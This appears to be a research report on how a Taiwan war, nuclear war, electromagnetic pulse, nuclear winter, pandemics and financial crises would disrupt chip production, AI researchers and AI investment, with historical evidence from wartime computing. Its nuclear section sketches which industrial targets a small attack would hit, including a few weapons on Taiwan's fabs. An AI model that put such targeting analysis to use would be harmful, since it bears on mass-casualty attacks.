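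South Korea's economy shrinks by 23% in this scenario, which matters for AI because the country makes memory chips. The economists also warn that a crash in AI shares and investment could push the total loss above their model's estimate. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* quotes Rhodium's warning that crucial data on chip supply chains are not public, so none of these totals is precise.

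If output of advanced electronics fell by 75%, AI could lose a smaller share of its chips. The model assumes that output falls in line with chip supply, and it does not account for which buyers would get the remaining chips. AI companies could outbid phone makers, or governments could order fabs to serve AI companies first. Giving AI priority would have a limited effect on car production, since most car chips are made with older processes that are not used for AI processors.

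### How long would it take to replace Taiwan?

Whether the surviving fabs could supply AI depends heavily on Taiwan's share of production. AI chips use about 11% of leading-edge wafers. If Taiwan has 62% of capacity, as Bloomberg's economists assume, the other 38% is more than three times what AI chips use. If Taiwan has 92%, the figure in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the remaining 8% would not be enough. The higher figure is closer to the truth for the processes AI companies now use.

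TSMC's Arizona fabs are the easiest replacement because they already use its designs and methods. The first makes advanced chips, and TSMC plans to start production at a second in 2027. In 2025 the company said about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona, but most of that capacity has not been built yet. TSMC's first Japanese fab uses older processes that are unsuitable for leading AI processors.

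Samsung and Intel have suitable manufacturing processes, but engineers would need perhaps one to two years to adapt an AI chip to them, and making the first batch would then take more than three months. Chinese fabs would not help American companies during a war with China. Packaging could be as serious a problem as the processors, because TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, mostly in Taiwan. New packaging lines would take one to two years to set up.

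A new leading-edge fab started after a war begins would probably take four to five years to reach full output and a good yield. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later, with help from experienced Taiwanese engineers and a process that already worked well in Taiwan. Reaching full output and a good yield commonly takes another year or more. Emergency spending and simpler permits could shorten construction, and fabs already being built when the war began would be ready sooner.

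The supply of lithography machines would limit how quickly all of Taiwan's chipmaking capacity could be replaced. ASML sold between 40 and 55 extreme ultraviolet machines a year from 2021 to 2025, and Taiwan probably has at least 150, roughly three years of ASML's entire output. Replacing only the capacity that AI uses would take a few dozen machines, less than a year's output, if machines are needed in proportion to wafers.

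### Why AI would not stop at once

The data centers that already exist would keep running, and researchers could continue to find algorithms that get better results from the same chips. Suppose that, before the war, additional compute and better algorithms each accounted for half of AI progress. If the supply of new chips stopped completely and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at half speed. More generally, if a fraction *a* of the normal pace continues during a shortage of *T* years, then

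setback = *T* × (1 − *a*).

Better algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. If a shortage halved the rate of algorithmic progress too, overall progress would fall to a quarter of its normal speed.

| No new chips for | Setback at half speed | Setback at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 3.75 years |

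If transformative AI was already close, it could arrive during the shortage. If progress slowed to half speed, AI that was one year away would take two years, a delay of one year even if the shortage lasted ten.

The formula assumes that growth returns to its old rate once new chips arrive, which is optimistic if the replacement fabs are much smaller than Taiwan's. Installed chips also wear out, usually within a few years according to *An International Agreement*, though owners would keep them running longer in a shortage. But assuming a complete stop is pessimistic, since some production would survive outside Taiwan.

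A setback of one to four years seems most likely if a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs but left the rest of the industry working. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that war would derail transformative AI, but this does not imply a longer setback. Their estimate is for a world otherwise on course to have transformative AI by 2043, probably only shortly before then, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss that date. A delay of ten years or more would require either further damage, such as a long war that also shut down Korean memory plants, or a compute requirement so large that the world would have needed many new fabs even without a war.

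The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 exercises in which players act as governments and AI companies. Its *About Us* page reports that Taiwan is sometimes invaded and that most exercises still end in superintelligence. This is weak evidence, because the exercises begin after a company has built an AI that programs better than any human. They illustrate how little a chip shortage might matter at that stage.

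### Who would gain ground?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could give China a decisive lead. China already makes some of its own AI chips, while American companies rely on Taiwan for nearly all of theirs. But the United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China since 2022. Even if American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need almost three years to catch up.

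Doubling every year would be difficult for China during a war. Bloomberg's economists expect disrupted supplies to leave Chinese manufacturers 30% short of chips, and China would lose the foreign AI chips it still buys. Captured fabs would be little use without foreign parts and software. China would gain far more from a political settlement that left the fabs working, although the United States might then extend its export controls to Taiwan.

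In the first year or two of a war, the American companies that already own the most chips would probably benefit most, because smaller rivals could no longer buy enough to compete. The longer the chip shortage lasted, the more it would favor China.

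## What would a nuclear war or severe pandemic do to chip production?

If a war destroyed only Taiwan's fabs, other countries could start to build replacements using machines, materials and engineers from outside the island. A larger nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic could make those unavailable too.

### A few nuclear weapons

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for the US Senate, estimated that a nuclear attack on a single city, Detroit or Leningrad, would kill between 220,000 and 2.5 million people. If the city had no chip factories, they would all survive, and the attack would harm the industry through markets and trade. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025), in *Global Nuclear Effects*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), warn that even one weapon could disrupt markets, supply chains and digital networks around the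 world.

*Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger, 2025) models how economic failures would spread through world trade after a nuclear war. The losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026). That is a small fraction of the $10.6 trillion that Bloomberg's economists expect a war over Taiwan to cost, but the model covers financial failure, not ruined factories.

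A few weapons could do far more harm if the attacker chose the right factories. OTA asked a contractor to plan an attack with ten Soviet missiles that would cause damage the American economy would take as long as possible to repair. The contractor chose oil refineries, which were clustered, fragile and slow to rebuild. OTA calculated that the missiles' 80 one-megaton warheads would destroy 64% of American refining capacity and kill about 5 million people.

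Destroying leading-edge chipmaking would take far fewer weapons. A one-megaton weapon would wreck refineries up to 6.9 km away. That distance scales with the cube root of the explosive power, so a 100-kiloton weapon would do similar damage out to about 3.2 km. Half a dozen such weapons on TSMC's three clusters in Taiwan could probably destroy most of the world's leading-edge production. They would also kill many of the engineers, which sabotage or conventional missiles might not. OTA expected a nuclear attack on Philadelphia's refineries to kill 135,000 of the 155,000 people who lived within two miles of them.

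The damage would then spread to industries that had not been hit. With a third of its refining capacity left, the United States would ration fuel to the armed forces, farms, railways and police. Carmakers, airlines and plastics plants would close, and their workers would have less to spend. OTA also expected credit and contracts to break down, because nobody would know what goods would sell or at what price. It compared the possible result to the years 1929 to 1933. Chips are now a bottleneck similar to fuel, because cars, telephone networks, power grids and the machines that make chips all need them.

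Damage some distance away can also stop a fab. Two of Philadelphia's four main power plants would be badly damaged, but OTA thought the others could cover emergency needs, since much of the city's industry would no longer be using electricity. Emergency power would not be enough for a fab. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, production took about six weeks to return to normal, even though the building was intact and the rest of the country could help.

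### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere would do its damage electromagnetically, without blast or fire on the ground. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and the electrons give off an electromagnetic pulse as they curve in the Earth's magnetic field. This burst of radio energy lasts less than a millionth of a second and can burn out electronics. A slower disturbance follows and drives currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does.

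The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion reaches everything within sight of the explosion, though it weakens with distance. If the explosion is 400 km up, the pulse reaches about 2,200 km in every direction, so one weapon over the East China Sea could affect fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan at once.

Experts disagree about how much equipment would fail. In 1962 an American test 400 km above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Modern electronics are more delicate. A commission appointed by Congress warned in 2008 that the American grid could take months or years to recover from an attack. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, concluded that one weapon could black out a region but not the whole country, and would destroy few large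 transformers. Power companies would have to pay for better protection, so the institute's lower estimate should be treated with some caution.

Even under the lower estimate, a regional blackout would ruin unfinished wafers in fabs. If the pulse also destroyed control boards inside the machines, repairs would require new chips and visits from foreign specialists. NTI's list of questions that still need research includes how a pulse, and the grid and telecommunications failures that would follow, would affect financial technology.

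### A regional war and nuclear winter

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would destroy no leading-edge fabs, because neither country has any. But it would kill many chip designers, since about a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, according to the Indian government. The larger danger to chipmaking is nuclear winter, a period of global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities.

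The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometers away, and the blast breaks buildings open and starts more. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that these fires can merge into a firestorm if there is enough to burn, and that the rising hot air then carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight there, which heats it and lifts it higher, and the ground below gets darker, colder and drier. Jehn writes that cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two to three years after the war. Crops would then ripen too slowly or die of cold.

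The best-known estimate of the resulting famine, by Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), combines models of climate, crops and fisheries:

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | Fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
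| US–Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. The first assumption accounts for all the starvation in the smallest war, since the remaining food would be enough for everyone if it were shared evenly. The larger war scenarios may also be too large. India and Pakistan have roughly 350 warheads between them, fewer than the 500 assumed. The National Academies committee proposed 150 warheads for a regional war and 2,000 for a major one, and thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them.

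### The dispute over soot

Scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a very different result for the 100-weapon war. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires directly, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. The fires generated about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but most of it stayed below 12 km, where weather soon removes it. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes between 9 and 13 km up, the climate responded much as in earlier studies. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the soot would rise that high.

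The answer depends on how well modern cities burn. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to the groups' different assumptions about the source of the soot and the type of fire. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* also modelled individual plumes, and Jehn cites it as evidence that the climate results depend heavily on how much fuel the fires have. Published estimates imply anything from no nuclear winter to a certain one. Jehn adds that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code, and that most studies predicting severe cooling rely on the same simulations.

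Newer work has tested the later steps more than this one. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation with a British climate model in which a small war cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of about 4°C in the United States. The effects lasted roughly six years. Gizmodo's *Nuclear Winter Would Be Even Worse Than We Thought* reports that researchers at Pennsylvania State University found that corn production fell by up to 87% in their worst case, close to the 90% in the table. But global climate and crop models are too coarse to show whether a firestorm would form in a particular city.

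The National Academies committee did not choose between the two sides. It ran no models and concluded that the uncertainties were too large to connect a given war to a given outcome. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the disagreement since the 1980s has been between university scientists and the weapons laboratories, and argues that the laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger. That interest is a reason to want their code published, but it does not show that their models keep soot too low in the atmosphere. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Until then, serious cooling after a small regional war seems possible but not likely enough to assume. It is more plausible after a large war, which would involve more powerful weapons and many more burning cities.

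### Why food matters to fabs

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan import most of their calories, so a food crisis would hit these chipmaking countries early. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski et al., 2025) found that a severe loss of sunlight would cut food imports by 50% to 100% in many countries. World food stores hold about three-quarters of a year's supply. All three are rich enough to outbid most buyers, as they did for helium, but that won't help if exporters refuse to sell. Several exporters refused during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, when the shortage was far smaller.

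Research on resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight, makes the outlook less bleak. Candidates include seaweed, protein grown by microbes in tanks, and hardier crops moved to warmer regions. Jehn reports that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. Researchers have mostly relied on models and have hardly begun to examine how governments would keep trading in such a crisis. For Taiwan or South Korea, trade is the more important question because their farmland is limited.

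Island refuges would help chip production less than they would help people survive. In simulations by Xia and colleagues, Australia keeps much of its food supply even after a US–Russia war, mainly because its wheat survives, and New Zealand also does better than most countries. Both could preserve universities, government and a technically educated population. But neither makes leading-edge chips, and New Zealand depends on imported fuel and medicines.

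### A full exchange

The largest hypothetical attack in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study used thousands of warheads and would have killed between 35% and 77% of Americans within thirty days. The office doubted whether the United States would ever again be an organized, industrial and powerful country. Arsenals have shrunk since, but 2,000 warheads could still destroy most large cities in the countries involved.

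Production would keep falling after the explosions stopped. OTA expected Soviet factories to use up their inventories and then close after such an attack, while transport declined for lack of fuel. Survivors would have to start producing as much as they consumed and wore out before their stocks ran out. If they failed, lower consumption would weaken workers and reduce production further. OTA thought this spiral could return the American economy to something like that of the Middle Ages. It expected enough equipment to survive, and considered organization the harder problem. People will not leave home to work if looters may come, or if there is no money to pay them.

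A war between the United States and Russia might leave the main Asian fabs standing. The 4,400-weapon scenario includes attacks on those two countries, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China, but not on Taiwan or South Korea. Their fabs would still lose the foreign software, parts and chemicals they depend on, and imported fuel for their power plants would soon run short.

A war between the United States and China would involve fewer warheads than a war between the United States and Russia, perhaps the 400 in the National Academies' middle scenario, but more of them would probably fall near the fabs, because American bases in Japan and South Korea would be targets. It could kill far fewer people but do just as much harm to chipmaking. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, think that in either case failing supply chains could cause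 widespread industrial collapse worldwide. A paper from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory concludes that analysts have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war and that a complete assessment won't be possible for the foreseeable future.

### What Covid-19 did to chips

A pandemic doesn't damage buildings or machines, and Covid-19 stopped very few fabs. Governments exempted them from lockdowns. Most of the work is automated, and cleanroom workers already wear masks and full-body suits in filtered air. Yangtze Memory, a chipmaker in Wuhan, kept producing while the rest of the city was locked down. Worldwide chip sales rose by 6.5% in 2020 and about 26% in 2021.

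The pandemic chip shortage was therefore mainly a problem of demand. Carmakers cancelled their orders in the spring of 2020, just as people working at home were buying computers. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, the fabs had already sold the capacity to other customers. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce car production by 7.7 million vehicles in 2021. The US Commerce Department found that the median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The Texas storm and a fire at Naka, the Renesas site that the 2011 earthquake had wrecked, made the shortage worse.

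Infections did more damage in packaging and testing, which need more people working close together. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, and outbreaks and lockdowns closed plants there in 2021. That June, King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese testing company, stopped work for two days after an outbreak among migrant workers and expected to lose about a third of the month's output.

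### A much deadlier pandemic

Far more workers would stay at home in a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19. In a 2006 survey of public health staff in Maryland, nearly half said they would probably not report for work during an influenza pandemic. Fab engineers have less of a duty to take such risks than health workers do.

Specialist maintenance would probably fail before ordinary production work. Suppose that chipmaking depends on 1,000 different jobs, and that only five people within reach know how to do each one. If each person has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance that at least one job has nobody to do it is about 1%. If absence rises to 40%, about ten jobs will have nobody. A fourfold rise in absence therefore increases the expected number of uncovered jobs about a thousandfold. Real absences would cluster because colleagues infect each other, which makes the danger greater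 at low rates of absence. During Covid-19, ASML's engineers guided some repairs remotely through video headsets, but these repairs still required someone at the machine.

Fabs also depend on people who work elsewhere. In 2020, 37 employees of New York's grid operator lived at its control centers to avoid infection. About 400,000 sailors were stuck on their ships past the end of their contracts because ports would not allow crew changes. Air freight became scarce when airlines grounded passenger planes, which normally carry about half of it. These systems kept working because most people were still willing to do their jobs. If half of all sailors and power plant operators refused to work, Taiwan could run short of fuel even with its fabs fully staffed.

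Companies could house workers on site, as chipmakers in Shanghai did during the city's 2022 lockdown. A fab could do this for a couple of months, but it would be much harder for hundreds of suppliers in a dozen countries, or for workers whose families are in danger at home. Protective equipment, high pay and an early vaccine would help more, but governments would have strong reasons to provide them to power and food workers before chip workers.

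### When production would stop altogether

Global chipmaking would stop if every fab lacked something essential for longer than its stocks lasted. These are rough judgments of what different disasters would do in their first year or two:

| Disaster | Leading-edge chips | Older kinds of chips |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon far from any fab | Brief disruption | Brief disruption |
| Several weapons on Taiwan's fabs | Most production lost | Moderate fall |
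| India–Pakistan war, food trade continues | Moderate fall | Moderate fall |
| Pandemic that kills 1% of humanity | Moderate fall, perhaps short stoppages | Moderate fall |
| Pandemic that kills 10%, with many essential workers at home for months | Probably stops | Large fall |
| 400 warheads on the United States and East Asia | Almost certainly stops | Large fall |
| 2,000 warheads on the major powers | Stops | Probably stops almost everywhere |

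Leading-edge production would stop first because it needs working suppliers in East Asia, Europe and North America. Fabs can stockpile spare parts, but some of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography keep for only months, so a year-long halt in trade between continents would probably stop production. Production of older chips would be harder to stop because China, Japan, Europe, the United States and Singapore all make them, with simpler machines and more alternative suppliers. It would end only if nearly all of these places lost reliable electricity or food. Singapore, for example, imports more than 90% of its food, so its production could stop even if no warhead hit it.

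## What do disasters do to researchers and investment?

A disaster that spared every fab could still slow AI by killing or scattering researchers, or by frightening the investors who pay for chips. Historical evidence suggests that losing people does the longest damage. Some German universities that lost scientists in the 1930s had still not made up for the loss almost fifty years later, while those that lost buildings in the Second World War recovered in less than twenty. The Great Depression did lasting harm to independent inventors, but large companies went on inventing.

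### Scientists and buildings

Economists can study the effects of disasters by comparing researchers who suffered one with similar researchers who escaped by luck. Waldinger (2016) did this in *Bombs, brains, and science* for science departments at German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, so some departments lost many of their best people while others lost nobody. Allied bombs later destroyed some departments' buildings but not others.

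A 10% loss of scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ), and the effect lasted until at least 1980. A 10% loss of buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect had disappeared by the early 1960s. Losing star scientists did the most harm, partly because stars attract other good scientists. But a chemist in the 1930s needed far less equipment than many researchers do now, so buildings and machines may matter more today.

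Losing equipment can also do lasting damage if nobody sells a replacement. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at European and North American research institutions. They matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average, and their output showed no sign of recovery after twenty years.

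Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. The lasting losses were of materials they had made themselves, such as the genetic strains, developed over 14 years, that burned in a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Scientists in older laboratories often recovered even from these losses by changing their research topic. These results are compatible with Waldinger's because a department can replace a scientist by hiring, while a scientist can't easily redo years of work.

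Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that the war had damaged buildings at 22 of Ukraine's top 100 universities. Papers from the 100 universities fell by about 10%, from 8,709 in 2021 to 7,857 in 2022. They think the main causes were the loss of scientists and of contact with foreign colleagues, but it was too early to be sure because papers often appear long after the research. The number of scientists who had left was also unknown. About 5% of 535 leading scientists had published from a foreign institution, while a survey of a broader group put emigration at 19%.

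### When a star dies or a border closes

A researcher's death hurts close colleagues more than it hurts the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that after 112 leading academics died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output suffered a lasting fall of 5% to 8%. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died while still active. Former collaborators published 21% fewer papers in those fields, but other scientists published 9% more. Within five years these newcomers had made up for the whole decline, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Many of them had apparently been reluctant to challenge the scientist who died.

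Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying this finding to fields organized differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where a few large teams share very expensive machines. Leading AI research is closer to particle physics. Taking over a dead researcher's work requires access to tens of thousands of chips, so a rival company can do it but a talented outsider usually can't.

Disasters can also cut researchers off from one another, even when none of them die. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines the First World War and the boycott that Allied scientists then imposed on colleagues from Germany and its wartime allies. After 1914, the share of citations to recent work from the opposing side fell by about 85%. Citations to the opposing side's prewar work did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists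 were unaware of the new results rather than unwilling to cite them.

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, who had depended on foreign work, published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to American biologists, who had not. The decline was at least twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%.

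A war over Taiwan could divide American and Chinese AI researchers in the same way. It would probably harm research less than the split of 1914 did, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret. The harm would be greater for the side that had learned more from the other's published work.

### Research during Covid-19

In *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed 4,535 senior scientists in the United States and Europe in April 2020. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54, and their research time by 24%. Research time fell by 30% to 40% in laboratory sciences such as chemistry, while computer science had one of the smallest declines. Having a child of five or younger was associated with a further 17% decline. Only 1.6% of the scientists they contacted responded, so the averages are uncertain.

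By January 2021, scientists had regained most of their lost working hours and were working only 2.2 hours a week less than before the pandemic, according to *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021). But those who did not work on Covid-19 had started 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019, with similar declines in almost every field. Because projects take years to produce papers, publication counts from 2020 would have missed much of this loss.

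A 24% cut in research time for three months amounts to about three weeks of lost work. Even if researchers at AI companies had lost as much time as the average scientist, the direct setback would have been tiny. A pandemic that kept researchers apart for years could do more harm, especially if new ideas depend on meeting in person.

### What carries over to AI

Unlike a German physics department, AI companies can copy much of their knowledge, because their code, training data, experimental records and trained models are computer files. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on one large drive. These files resemble the equipment that the scientists in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study made themselves, except that a copy stored elsewhere would survive a fire. The chips are more like equipment that laboratories can buy, though after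 a war there might be none for sale.

The judgment of experienced researchers is harder to copy. At each leading company, a fairly small group decides which ideas deserve an expensive training run, and few people elsewhere have done that job. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have such groups, so a disaster at one company would slow AI progress worldwide much less than it slowed that company. A disaster that struck all three would slow worldwide progress more.

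Researchers who flee can also continue their work elsewhere. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had escaped Nazi Germany. When scientists survive and move, studies of the universities they left therefore overstate the loss to the world. AI researchers can move more easily than most because they can use computers remotely, although a wartime government might stop them from leaving or from working for foreign companies.

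AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research, so losing people is less damaging than it was in the 1930s. The size of the difference depends on whether AI can take over the tasks that people still do. Suppose AI does 70% of a laboratory's work and a disaster removes half the staff. Output falls by 15% if the AI and the remaining staff carry on as before, but it could fall by half if every project needs a person to approve it and judge the results. The loss is probably closer to 15% for coding and closer to half for decisions about what to study. Relying on AI also makes research more vulnerable to power cuts, which would stop the AI systems as well as the experiments.

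### Skills that are hard to write down

Chipmaking relies more on tacit skills, which people learn by practice and can't fully explain. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and all the successful teams had contact with people who had already built one.

A leading-edge fab has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its engineers tune hundreds of machines that affect one another, and they often need months of testing to learn why wafers are failing. Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy for new fabs was to reproduce an existing fab down to details such as the length of pipes, because engineers couldn't be sure which details mattered. TSMC had its own designs, machines and written procedures for its first Arizona fab, but in 2023 it postponed production because too few local workers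 could install the equipment.

The hardest people to replace are probably those who raise chip yields, maintain lithography machines and make precision parts such as mirrors. AI can search a fab's records for the cause of a fault, but someone still has to carry out the repair. In a 2025 trial, AI failed to improve novices' success at basic laboratory tasks, which is a reason for caution about relying on it to help inexperienced people do this work, although models have improved since. If a war killed or scattered TSMC's engineers, losing them could delay chip production for longer than losing AI researchers would delay software.

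### Invention during the Great Depression

Disasters can also cut off funding. The Great Depression is the best historical test of this because it ruined thousands of banks but left factories and laboratories standing. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) uses a century of American patents to compare places that the crisis hit hard with places it hit less. Patenting by independent inventors fell sharply in the worst-hit places and stayed low, mostly because inventors had lost access to finance. Large firms there patented more, and young, inexperienced inventors accounted for much of the increase.

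The loss was smaller than the number of missing patents suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, *Crisis Innovation*, Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti found no change in how often later patents cited the inventions, so the missing patents were probably among the less important ones. Inventors also moved into firms, where their patents eventually had more influence. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* reports that patenting fell much less nationwide among firms than among independent inventors.

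Nanda and Nicholas (2014) found in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* that failing banks reduced both the number and the quality of firms' inventions, particularly in capital-intensive industries. The national effect was milder because many research-intensive firms were in places with healthier banks or needed less capital. Some of the damage was slow to appear. *Patenting in an Entrepreneurial Region during the Great Depression* concludes that in Cleveland, a center of invention in the 1920s, the Depression kept a new generation of inventors from emerging.

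The economic historian Alexander Field nevertheless called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century. He estimated that total factor productivity, the output that extra workers and capital can't explain, grew by 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s. Manufacturers employed about 11,000 people in research in 1933 and almost 28,000 in 1940. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer later revised the productivity figures and rejected the claim that the 1930s were the century's best period.

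Field's evidence is compatible with the fall in patents, because patents record new inventions and productivity also grows when firms adopt older ones. Even if Field ranked the decade too highly, a severe depression need not stop technical progress. This weakens the base rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used for depressions, since the only depression they counted may not have slowed American technology much.

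### How exposed is AI investment?

The AI industry resembles the large firms of the 1930s in some ways and the capital-intensive ones in others. Most of the spending comes from a few very profitable companies, but The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reports that two of them, Alphabet and Meta, now spend more cash than they bring in. The $3 trillion also includes commitments by Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, some of which are leases of up to 30 years.

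Long commitments would keep construction going through a short panic but become a burden in a long slump. In a war over Taiwan, companies could owe rent on data centers they couldn't get chips for.

Reliance on borrowing is a more immediate weakness. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026). If they lost $300 billion of funding and replaced none of it, their investment would fall by about 40%, to $440 billion, which is still slightly more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. This calculation is rough because the bond total may include other companies and excludes private loans.

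A long slump would be more serious because AI compute has been growing so fast. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales had always grown at that rate, the chips sold in 2026 would make up 60% of all AI compute. Three more years of sales at the 2026 level would then multiply the total by 2.8, which the old trend would have achieved in 1.1 years. The setback in compute would be 1.9 years. If compute accounts for half of AI progress, as in the earlier example of a chip shortage, the setback in progress is half as long:

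| Chip sales for three years | Total compute afterwards | Setback in compute | Setback in AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 16 times as much | None | None |
| Stay at the 2026 level | 2.8 times as much | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Fall 40% below the 2026 level | 2.1 times as much | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Stop | No change | 3 years | 1.5 years |

If sales held steady instead of growing, the setback would be more than half as large as if they stopped completely. The table probably overstates the effect of a fall in spending, because each dollar buys more computing power every year. Growth might also have slowed without a crash, in which case a slump would cause less delay.

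Investors were already nervous before any disaster. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026) reports that an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November. In early December the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index of mostly technology shares, was about 12% below its October record, compared with a 78% fall when the dot-com boom ended between 2000 and 2002. The optical cables laid during that boom carried internet traffic for decades, but AI chips become outdated within several years, so less of today's investment would still be useful after a long slump.

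## Do wars and crises speed up computing and AI?

Governments at war often pay for research that no investor would fund, and computing gained a great deal from such spending between 1940 and 1970. If a crisis led governments to fund AI in the same way, it might delay transformative AI less than the damage to fabs and laboratories alone would, or even bring it forward.

### The first electronic computers

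In 1943 British codebreakers were trying to read messages encrypted by a German machine called Lorenz. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer, proposed an electronic machine with about 1,600 vacuum tubes, the glass components used to switch currents before transistors. Several experts doubted that so many tubes could work reliably together. Flowers's team built the machine, Colossus, in about eleven months, and Britain had ten of them by the end of the war.

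The US Army needed firing tables, which gunners use to aim, faster than people with desk calculators could work them out. It paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a general-purpose computer with about 18,000 tubes. The team finished too late for the war. ENIAC's first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, as the economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) writes in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*

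The American and British governments both took a technical risk because of urgent wartime need, but only ENIAC, the American machine, led quickly to an industry. Its designers founded a computer company in 1946. Britain dismantled most of its Colossus machines and kept them secret until the 1970s, so their designer, Tommy Flowers, could not use them to win commercial work.

The war also stopped some projects. John Atanasoff demonstrated an electronic calculating machine at Iowa State in 1940, but left it unfinished in 1942 to work for the navy. In Berlin, Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in 1941. The German government refused to fund an electronic successor because it did not consider the work important to the war, and Allied bombs destroyed the original in 1943.

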